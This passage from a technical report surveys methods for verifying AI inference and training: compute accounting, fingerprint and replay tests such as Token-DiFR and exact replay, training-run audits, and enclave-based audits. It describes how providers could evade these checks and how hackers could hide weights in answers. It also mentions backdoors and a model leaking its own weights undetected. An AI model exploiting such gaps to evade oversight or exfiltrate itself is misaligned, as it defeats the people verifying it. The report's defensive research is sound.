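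Memory challenges might also work while the machine is in use. The verifier would ask for random pieces of the data that the prover claims to have in memory, such as the weights of an approved model, and would receive hashes of those pieces. This would show that the approved model is in memory, but it would not rule out other data being there too. No general protocol for this exists yet, and the machine would have to continue its normal work while answering the challenges.

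### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work the prover has declared with the work its chips could have done. If each of the example site's 10,000 chips can produce 2,000 tokens a second, as assumed in the storage estimate, the site could produce about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. If its verified records contain 1.3 trillion, they account for about 75% of its capacity. The remaining capacity is equivalent to about 2,500 chips running all day.

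If the company said that demand was low overnight, the verifier could check this against the power readings, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. If the site's power use stayed near its maximum all night, the company would have to explain what the chips were doing.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that a prover whose records pass enough checks would not have had the time or spare chips to run anything else. The argument holds only if the verifier knows the site's true capacity. Suppose better software lets each chip at a 10,000-chip site produce 2,500 tokens a second, but the verifier still assumes 2,000. A log that seems to account for the whole site would then leave a fifth of its capacity unexplained, equivalent to 2,000 chips.

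Overestimating how many tokens the chips should produce would cause false alarms. A larger model produces fewer tokens per second on the same chips, so an honest company that switched to one might appear to be hiding something. Throughput also depends on the length of the requests and how many each chip handles at once.

The working draft therefore suggests simulating how much memory and computing power each declared workload should need, then comparing the simulation with what the site produced. Replay could supply some of the details, such as how many requests a chip processed together. The draft says others are working on this kind of accounting but cites no published results, so the accuracy of the accounting is unknown.

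If accounting at the example site were accurate to within 5%, up to 1.08 million of its 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days could go unexplained. That is five times the 216,000 left over when verified records cover 99% of chip-hours, and even 216,000 could easily be enough to fine-tune an existing model.

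## Checking which model produced an output

Network taps can record every answer that leaves the example site, but the records don't show which model produced them. The company may want to replace the approved model with a smaller or older one, which would cost less to serve. It could also compress the approved model, usually by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to 4. The compressed model often gives the same answers, so customers may not notice.

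*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven of them gave answers that didn't match the statistics of the original weights. A mismatch can be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

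Researchers have paid fairly little attention to this problem. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of AI services. It defines "service integrity" as meaning that the answers are statistically close to those of the model the customer paid for and that the bill matches the published price. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together made up only 13.3% of the research it counted. The review also found that customers on their own can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. What a verifier can check therefore depends heavily on how much access the provider gives it.

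### Tests that need only the interface

A customer who can only send prompts and read answers has to rely on statistics, because most services give different answers to the same prompt. In a two-sample test, the customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same model. Gao and colleagues call their version model equality testing. It measures how similar two answers are by comparing them position by position, and then calculates

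difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55. The difference is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12, whereas two sets from the same model should give a result near zero. To test whether 0.12 could be chance, the customer can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation many times. If only one random split in a thousand gives 0.12 or more, the service is probably running something different.

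Tests like this can miss small changes. Karvonen and colleagues point to a related test that compares each answer with about 100 answers from a trusted copy. Its developers report that it could not reliably detect when a model had been compressed to 8 bits.

Bruckner's method, published in July 2026, needs only one word per answer. It relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. The full set has ten questions, each in four languages, and also covers topics such as colours, animals, cities and coin flips.

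To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each question and averages the results. The divergence is 0 if both models give each answer at the same rate and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one model always says 42, and another says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. The service passes if its average divergence from a trusted copy is below a threshold.

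In a test on 165 models, the best balanced threshold rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 one-word queries, both error rates were 10.6%. Collecting all the data cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

The test takes few enough resources to repeat every day, but a failed test is only a reason to look further. If 50 of 1,000 services had swapped their model, a test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 services that had not.

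The test was also less accurate when the trusted copy ran at a different provider. Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen impostor looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine model. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880, perhaps partly because some of those providers really were serving something different.

For example, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an openly available Qwen model as two samples from the same model typically are to each other. Bruckner presents such findings as statistical deviations, not accusations, and notes that they can have innocent explanations.

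The main test used entirely different models as impostors, so the 7.3% doesn't measure how well the method detects a compressed copy of the right model. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before they answer, and has not measured how much fingerprints change over several months.

Any interface-only test is also limited to the questions sent. At the example site, a government that sends 120 questions learns which model answered them, but nothing directly about the other 10 million requests that quarter. The company might also treat questions differently if it suspects they are tests.

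### Replay and rounding errors

With the company's cooperation, the verifier can replay a random sample of real requests with the approved weights. Replay is faster than the original generation because the verifier already has the full text and can process it in a single forward pass, while the company's chips had to generate it one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that replay is three to five times as fast. A zero-knowledge proof could replace replay but would need far more computation.

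Unfortunately, two honest runs of the same model may not produce exactly the same numbers. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 1,004 rounds down to 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

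An AI chip splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines the results. How it splits and combines them depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. The same prompt may therefore give slightly different numbers at quiet and busy times.

The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two possible next tokens have almost the same score. If rounding changes which token scores higher, everything the model writes afterwards may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

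Services usually also add randomness on purpose. A common method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature controls how large these random numbers are. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce them exactly, and only the rounding differences remain. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens then matched. Where they didn't, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives.

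### Token-DiFR, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues used this to develop Token-DiFR, which works as follows:

1. The provider and verifier agree on the weights, the number of bits per weight, the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed.
2. The provider answers a request as usual and keeps the tokens.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and gets a score for every possible token at each position.
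4. It adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token it would have chosen.
5. It calculates a margin, which is the total for its own token minus the total for the provider's token. If the tokens are the same, the margin is zero.
6. It averages the margins over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

The verifier caps very large margins so that a few odd tokens don't dominate the average.

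Suppose the answer so far is "I went home by", the temperature is 1, and the verifier calculates these totals:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| train | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| bus | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| plane | 3.1 | −0.2 | 2.9 |

The verifier would have picked "train". If the provider's answer has "bus" instead, the margin is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "plane", the margin is 2.4, which is much harder to explain.

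Suppose the threshold is an average margin of 0.03. A ten-token answer with nine matches and one margin of 0.1 averages 0.01 and passes. Another ten-token answer with eight matches and margins of 0.1 and 0.9 averages 0.10 and fails.

Ten tokens are too few in practice, because a compressed model often picks the same tokens as the original. For the uncompressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of margins were 0.12 or less, while for a version compressed to 4 bits, at least 1% of tokens had a margin above 1. The verifier needs to check enough tokens to catch these rare disagreements.

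Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, but that AUC includes thresholds that produce many false alarms. The table shows the AUC over only the thresholds with under 1% false alarms, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model tested. A value of 0.5 still means guessing.

| Change to the service | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
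| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Token-DiFR missed the temperature change here because the honest runs came from two types of chip and so varied more. When the provider and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A simpler score that ignores the seed did detect the change that Token-DiFR missed, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several scores side by side. However, the simpler score fell to near chance against a provider that was trying to fool it, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

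At a temperature of zero, the software adds no random numbers, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the check without knowing a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B at this setting, using about 500,000 tokens from each. As advertised, Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version. The other three services differed more. Two of them used an older format for wrapping the user's message, which probably explains much of the difference. A failed check may therefore mean only that the service and the checker used different settings.

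Whoever runs the replay needs the model's weights, so customers can use it to check open models themselves, but not closed models such as Claude. At the example site, the replay would have to run in a facility that the company trusts with its weights. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. They expect a version of the method to work if the provider records what happened to each draft.

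### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

When two models choose the same token, that token doesn't help Token-DiFR distinguish them. The models' internal numbers, called activations, may still differ, so the provider could record some of them while generating the answer. The verifier then replays the text and compares the resulting activations with the provider's record.

TOPLOC, an earlier method of this kind, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, which instead combines thousands of activations into a few numbers using a randomly chosen formula that both sides know. In their tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from four tokens.

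The provider has to store or send extra data for this. Activation-DiFR needed 0.375 bytes per token, and TOPLOC 0.75, to detect 8-bit compression of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory with near-perfect accuracy. At its estimated capacity of 1.7 trillion tokens a day, the example site would have to store or send about 640 gigabytes a day for Activation-DiFR. When the provider and verifier used different chips and a noisier model, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC 32, even for slightly lower accuracy.

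With both methods, matching activations show that the approved model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Token-DiFR doesn't have this weakness. This weakness matters little to a customer worried about a provider cutting costs, because the provider saves nothing if it has to run the full model anyway. It matters much more to a government that wants to know where the text came from. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using both kinds of check for critical applications.

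### Exact replay

All these methods allow for small numerical differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that the verifier doesn't have to. In its experiments on NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit as long as the conditions were the same. What looks like random noise is mostly the effect of conditions that nobody wrote down. The prover would need to record five things:

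1. The type of chip.
2. The exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that ran.
3. How it split the model across chips.
4. The versions of all the software, including any custom code.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The fifth adds one number per forward pass. If the software processes prompts and generates answers in the same pass, the prover also has to record each request's stage and length.

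The exception is a kind of operation in which parts of the chip add their results to a total in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run. In the experiments, this operation appeared only in some software for models with compressed weights, and switching one such model to different software made its results repeatable.

An exact check either passes or fails. The prover can hash some of the numbers from the last layer, and the verifier can check whether its own run gives the same hash. The check can also reveal undeclared work, because if the company secretly adds requests to a batch, the larger batch may change the rounding in the results for the declared requests. This doesn't always work. Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect on the reading stage for prompts above about 4,000 tokens.

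The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the prover. The paper describes a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. In one test on part of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It failed for some short prompts on the H100, where NVIDIA's software used a method the program couldn't imitate. The program could help rival states check each other's work, since each state could run it on processors it made itself.

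Imitating a chip is slow, but checking only a random sample of requests limits the computation needed. For 3,200 sampled requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the arithmetic alone would require about three server processors running continuously. By the paper's estimate, imitating the chip would multiply this by at least ten. Much larger samples of very long requests could require thousands of processors.

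### Is exact replay practical?

A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact replay is much more demanding than it sounds. Every part of the software has to behave the same way each time, but much of it belongs to outside vendors, and any update could make the replay differ from the original output. Operators would have to freeze all their software or keep retesting it. The commenter expected this to slow down most honest work and push serious projects onto unmonitored chips.

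The person who wrote both the draft and the paper on exact replay answered that repeatable results are already normal for inference. Developers have good reasons to want them, and the verifier mainly needs to know the order of the additions, which reveals few trade secrets. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, which is a separate problem.

*EigenAI* (2026), which describes an inference system designed to give repeatable results, partly supports the reply. In the developers' own tests, every run matched on two separate H100 machines, even when the batch size varied by 20%, and the system was only 1.8% slower. No runs matched between an A100 and an H100, so the verifier does need to know the type of chip.

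*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found less consistency when the same request was repeated to the same model on a GPU, with answers matching token for token in 16 of 20 cases. If a fifth of honest records failed like this at the example site, about 60 of the 300 sampled records would be false alarms. The two sides would need to test the site's actual software before agreeing to treat a mismatch as a violation.

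The five-item list may also be too short for a real service. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes that the operator record, among other things, the driver version, the exact format of each prompt, the order of requests and what the system had saved from earlier requests. It describes these records as necessary for an exact match but not a guarantee of one. They mainly help the two sides find out why a replay failed.

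Software updates also burden a verifier, who would need to keep a working copy of every version the site had used. In the exact-replay experiments, one minor update to NVIDIA's software changed nothing, while a major one changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

A provider can also avoid rounding differences by computing with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses this method to get identical results on two families of ordinary processor. But the provider would have to switch to this kind of arithmetic, whereas exact replay works with the software many providers already use.

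A check that tolerates small differences is more realistic for a customer comparing several providers, because each provider has its own chips and software. Exact replay makes more sense at the example site, where the company can agree in advance to record everything the verifier needs.

### Data hidden in the answers

Replay can also protect the company. A hacker who controls its servers could try to steal the model by hiding pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. The answers would look normal, so a filter for strange text might miss them.

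*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes using a separate, well-protected server to check the answers with the same scores as Token-DiFR. When the seed is known, an honest server could usually have produced only one token at each position, so the hacker has very few chances to hide anything without failing the check.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of what a hacker could otherwise send. If a service sends out one terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The company would have much longer to discover the break-in, and the model might be out of date before the hacker had all of it. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions, a large difference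 for a service that checks many answers.

The remaining 0.5% is still about 5 gigabytes a day. Stealing a large model at that rate would be very slow, but it's enough to carry more than 800 million words of plain text a day. A government that worries about a secret workload's results leaving the site would therefore prefer exact replay.

Neither kind of replay would catch a model that gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. The verifier's copy would produce the same answer, and the check would pass.

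## Checking how a model was trained

Replay at the example site can show that the approved model produced an answer, but not how the developer trained that model. A regulator may want to know whether the training run stayed under a limit on computing power, and a customer who paid for fine-tuning may want to know whether the provider did all of it.

Testing the finished model often won't settle such questions. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to change its answers to ten chosen inputs. All ten answers changed, yet the model's accuracy on ordinary text was within 0.03 percentage points of an untampered model's.

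### Four claims about a training run

A verifier may want to settle any of these claims:

1. The run used no more than a stated amount of computation.
2. The training data included a certain dataset.
3. The training data left out certain material, such as customers' messages or the questions of a public test.
4. The released weights came from this run.

The verifier can work out how much computation the training required from the size of the model and the number of tokens, as long as it knows the starting weights. If those weights came from an earlier run, that run's computation counts too. The run should therefore start either from random weights that both sides can regenerate or from a model whose training history somebody has checked.

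It's harder to show that a developer didn't train on a dataset than to show that it did. A single verified training step can show that the developer used the dataset, but ruling that out requires a complete list of all the training data. Even with that list, an exact search would miss a reworded test question.

The fourth claim connects the other three to the product. Perfect records of one run say nothing about a model that came from another.

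### Commit, draw, retrain, compare

Most methods follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, at the end of each one.
2. During training, it commits to the code, the settings, the order of the data and every checkpoint.
3. After training, the two sides draw some segments at random.
4. For each of these, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, retrains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

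The first checkpoint must match the agreed starting weights, and the last must match the released model. Each segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, so the segments connect the starting weights to the released model.

A checkpoint used to replay training needs to contain more than the weights. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else affects the next update, including the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, even an honest replay may produce different weights.

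The comparison can be exact only if the developer has controlled the rounding differences that also affect inference. Otherwise the verifier has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide changes within that margin.

### A run of 1,000 segments

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. If each checkpoint stores every weight and two optimizer values per weight, at four bytes each, it takes up 96 gigabytes, and all the checkpoints together take up about 96 terabytes.

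The verifier retrains 50 segments, or 5% of the run. If the run took 1.7 million chip-hours, like the earlier estimate for Llama 3 8B, this would take about 86,000 chip-hours. Xia and colleagues give the exact chance of drawing at least one false segment:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

Here *N* is the number of segments, *k* is the number of false segments, *s* is the number drawn, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

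| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of drawing one in 50 | Segments needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Over 99% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |

This works well against a provider that skips a tenth of the training to save money, but badly against a small amount of harmful data. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. If those data points all fall within one segment, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of finding them.

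### Early schemes, 2021 to 2023

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The developer records intermediate weights and the data used at each step. The verifier reruns selected parts of the training, prioritizing those where the weights changed most, and accepts a part if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

Later critics found that proof-of-learning's "close enough" standard was too loose. Xia and colleagues warn that the small differences it permits can add up to a meaningful change in the model, and they cite a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues, "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think".

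Su and colleagues measured this with a simplified version of proof-of-learning. They counted an attack as successful if it passed the check and changed the answer it targeted. On Qwen3-4B, no attack succeeded when checkpoints were one step apart, but every attack succeeded when they were 2,000 steps apart. On ResNet-152, an image model, 60% succeeded even at one step. Su and colleagues were comparing proof-of-learning with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

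Proof-of-learning also starts from a run that the developer has declared, so it can't reveal an undeclared one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme that aims to cover both declared and undeclared runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show how training produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

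Inspectors then need to examine only some of the chips. Suppose a hidden run used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at the example site, and each of those 1,000 saved at least one snapshot of the run. A random sample of 30 chips would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it did, the company would have to explain weights that match none of its declared runs. The scheme relies on secure firmware and a complete chip registry, neither of which exists yet. It also needs a new variant of proof-of-learning, which the paper presents as an open technical problem.

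Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, avoids most of the retraining. Language models predict text unusually well for a short time after training on it. Each checkpoint should therefore predict the data that the developer says came just before it unusually well, and the verifier can test this.

Checking whether a model remembers its declared training data can support a claim that the data was used, but it's weak evidence that no other data was. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can remember all the declared data and still have learned from undeclared data. In Su and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, 86% of attacks succeeded against their version of this check, the same share as with no check.

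### Open-1B: every step can be replayed

Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, shows that exact replay can work for training as well as inference, at least for a small model. Anyone can repeat any step of its main training run on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors and get the same result to the last bit. One commenter on the working draft had doubted that the method would carry over to training.

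Gensyn fixed the order of every addition, both within a chip and between chips, and made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. An auditor with one chip can therefore do the work of each chip in the cluster in turn, add up the gradients in the cluster's order, update the weights and compare the hash of the result with the published hash.

Gensyn published the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. At the speed they measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes per step. To check a step halfway between two checkpoints, a volunteer would presumably also have to replay the 50 or so steps since the earlier one.

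If volunteers cover every step, they should catch even a single false one. If they cover a random 90% of the steps, a single false step has a 10% chance of going unnoticed.

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that training Open-1B this way cost about five times as much as training with optimised standard software. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and training took 27.8 days on 48 H100s. Hashing the training state added about 6 seconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 22, though Gensyn hopes to remove most of this delay by hashing on the GPU.

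Auditors may also have to trust Gensyn's software, since the paper describes its library of reproducible operations as proprietary. And the scheme depends on publishing all the training data, which most leading developers would refuse to do.

### Training Witnesses: the trainer does the checking

Liu and Sharma put almost all the work on the trainer. A program running alongside the training does the following at each update:

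1. It combines the weights into a much smaller set of numbers, using a fixed random formula, and hashes these numbers.
2. It hashes the training data and the optimizer's state.
3. With a set probability, 1% in the main tests, it replays the update and checks the result.
4. It signs the record and adds it to a chain, so that nobody can later change an earlier record without breaking the chain.

The verifier only has to check this chain, which it can do on one core of an ordinary processor. It can also ask whether a particular piece of text was in the training data.

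Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. When they swapped, added or removed enough data to poison a model, the system detected nearly every case.

The false data was spread evenly over the run, which makes it much easier to find. If it affected only one update, replaying 1% of updates would have a 1% chance of catching it.

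The system's main weakness is that the checking program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to make it hard to read or alter, and assume that the trainer can't forge its results. That may well be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, one of their intended uses. A government has much less reason to make the same assumption about a rival, because a secret key hidden in software is usually easier to extract than one in a protected chip. A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption but would be slower.

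### Checking outsourced fine-tuning

A customer who pays for fine-tuning usually owns the data and knows which settings the provider should use, which makes checking easier. OVIG is designed for this case and doesn't require exact replay. Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and measured how much the gradients differed. They set the limit for later checks at three times these differences. They compare gradients because a deviation that is clear in a gradient may be very small in the weights.

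OVIG caught every case where the provider skipped part of the data, reused an old gradient, calculated with lower precision or altered the inputs. It also stopped all the attacks on individual answers, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. It doesn't cover deviations that leave no visible trace in the gradients, or attacks on the optimizer's saved state.

Su and colleagues calculate that a committee of five could check 5% of a million-step run that trains 25 million of the model's weights, using 14.3% more computation in total than training alone. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the stored evidence from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

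The provider also pays a deposit, which it loses if it fails a check. Su and colleagues calculate that the deposit needed to deter cheating is about $493 if 5% of the run is checked, and $2,436 if 1% is checked.

An honest provider could lose this deposit through a false alarm. The false alarm rate was below 0.5% when the settings stayed the same. In the worst case, the check rejected 1.1% of honest segments because the limit came from one dataset and the provider trained on another. At that rate, 25 independent checks would have about a 24% chance of rejecting at least one honest segment. The customer should therefore measure the limit again for each new kind of job.

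ReplayAudit requires an exact match, so the auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. The paper's main idea is to concentrate the checks on suspicious steps. The provider reports the model's error and the size of the update at each step, and commits to these figures before the auditor draws a sample of steps to check. Most of the sample comes from the 15% of steps that look most unusual.

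In one test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three violations. The auditor sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported a false update size. Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took 145.

The benefit of choosing suspicious steps depends on the violation. When the provider had used the wrong learning rate, an audit with a 90% chance of drawing a bad step took 49% less time with this method in one test and 67% less in another. When the provider had skipped updates, the suspicious steps included none of the bad ones, and the audit took 38% longer than with a purely random sample. Xia and colleagues knew where the violations were when they chose these sample sizes, but a real auditor wouldn't.

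The costs of the four systems are hard to compare directly because they do different jobs:

| System | Largest training test | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-1B | Full training of 1.61 billion weights | About five times the normal cost | As many steps as the auditors choose to replay |
| Training Witnesses | Short runs of a model with 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | One processor core to check the certificate |
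| OVIG | Fine-tuning up to about 1 billion weights of a 4-billion-weight model | Storage and a deposit | Most of the 14.3% extra computation, for a 5% check |
| ReplayAudit | Fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model for 300 steps | 13–50% more time for a 7-billion-weight model | 145 seconds in the test above |

Both fine-tuning systems show the customer's data to whoever does the checking. This is no problem if the customer does the checking, but letting a committee of strangers see a hospital's records may be unacceptable.

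### Signed provenance records

Most developers don't offer any kind of replay. A cheaper option is a provenance record, a signed statement of where a model came from. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that it list:

- the datasets, with their versions and hashes, and how the developer sampled from them
- the training code and its settings
- the software environment
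- the type of chip
- the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and the finished weights.

The developer signs the record, which includes a hash of the weights file. A company that downloads the model can hash its copy and check that the result matches the hash in the record. Tan and colleagues suggest doing this automatically before a model enters a company's systems. A program would check the signature, scan the files for malicious code, and then admit the model, block it or set it aside for a person to examine.

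As with a commitment, the signature doesn't show that the statement is true. It is still valid if the developer trained on a dataset it didn't list, or if the model has a backdoor the developer doesn't know about. Many models have no signed record, and Tan and colleagues recommend treating these more cautiously. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't yet report test results.

Even so, if a replay or a whistleblower later contradicts a signed record, the developer can't say that it never made the claim.

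### From 48 chips to a frontier run

Open-1B is the largest of these demonstrations, and its training took roughly 5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Llama 3 8B, itself a small model, took about 160 times as many by the earlier estimate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 60,000 times as many as Open-1B.

It isn't clear how the slowdown from exact replay would change at that scale. Adding up gradients in a fixed order took 13% longer than the standard method on two servers, 59% longer on four and 3.5 times as long on six. Gensyn's method works best when the number of servers is a power of two, which six is not. But even in the best case, it needs two rounds of communication for four servers and ten for 1,024, and each round sends all the gradients again. Overall, exact replay took 6.8 times as long as standard software on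 one server but only 5.2 times as long on six, because the slow network slowed the standard software too.

Modern training also includes stages that are harder to replay. The tests of all four systems used datasets that existed before training started. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training material during training, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. The verifier would need to check that the right version of the model wrote each answer and that the answer received the right score. If the score depends on a website or another outside program, repeating the request later may give a different result. The developer would have to record the original response, and the verifier would need some reason to believe the record.

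Asynchronous training is also hard to check, because chips don't wait for each other before each update. Some gradients are therefore computed from slightly older weights, and the order in which gradients arrive depends on small delays that a replay won't reproduce. OVIG treats an old gradient as a violation, but old gradients are normal in asynchronous training. The developer would need to log which weights each chip used and when each gradient arrived, and agree with the verifier on how old a gradient may be.

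A training run across several sites may have all these difficulties, as well as slower connections and different types of chip. The verifier also needs records from every site. If one site is in a country that refuses inspections, the verifier can replay the work done elsewhere but has to trust the gradients from that site.

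## Checking confidential models and data without disclosing them

Many of these checks need data that the owner won't hand over. Replay needs the model's weights and customers' requests, and checking a fine-tuning job may mean reading a hospital's records. The verifier can have secrets too. A regulator testing a model for dangerous abilities has to hide its questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass.

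Suppose the regulator wants to put 500 secret questions to the approved model at the example site. The company won't send out the weights, and the regulator won't send in the questions. They have three options:

- run the test inside attested hardware that neither of them can look into
- run it on both sides' computers in a sealed room that lets out only the result
- let the company run it and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the result is correct.

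Whether the 500 questions are a good test of danger is a separate problem.

### Running the test inside attested hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for the first option. It uses an enclave, an isolated part of a server with encrypted memory, and works roughly like this:

1. A program starts inside the enclave and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation report that covers both the program and its public key.
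2. The company and the regulator check the report, then encrypt their files so that only this program can read them. The company sends the weights, and the regulator sends the questions and the scoring code.
3. The program runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, questions and scoring code. The program publishes this statement in a public log.

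A score out of 500 carries at most about 9 bits of information, so it reveals almost nothing about the weights or the questions.

The company could still test one model and serve another. To prevent this, customers can use the model through a second enclave, which compares the hash of the weights with the public log before loading them. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score.

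The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with other set-ups.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Score on a general knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
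| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without an enclave and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the unprotected processor with the GPU.

Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to have an overhead as low as 5 times. Even that estimate may be too high, since inference lost at most 40% of its speed in Asad and Grunseid's tests on protected GPUs.

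Compression is a more lasting concern. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full model, although it also had less room for context. The system can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave the same. If the company serves the full model, the regulator should test that one, especially when looking for an ability that compression might weaken.

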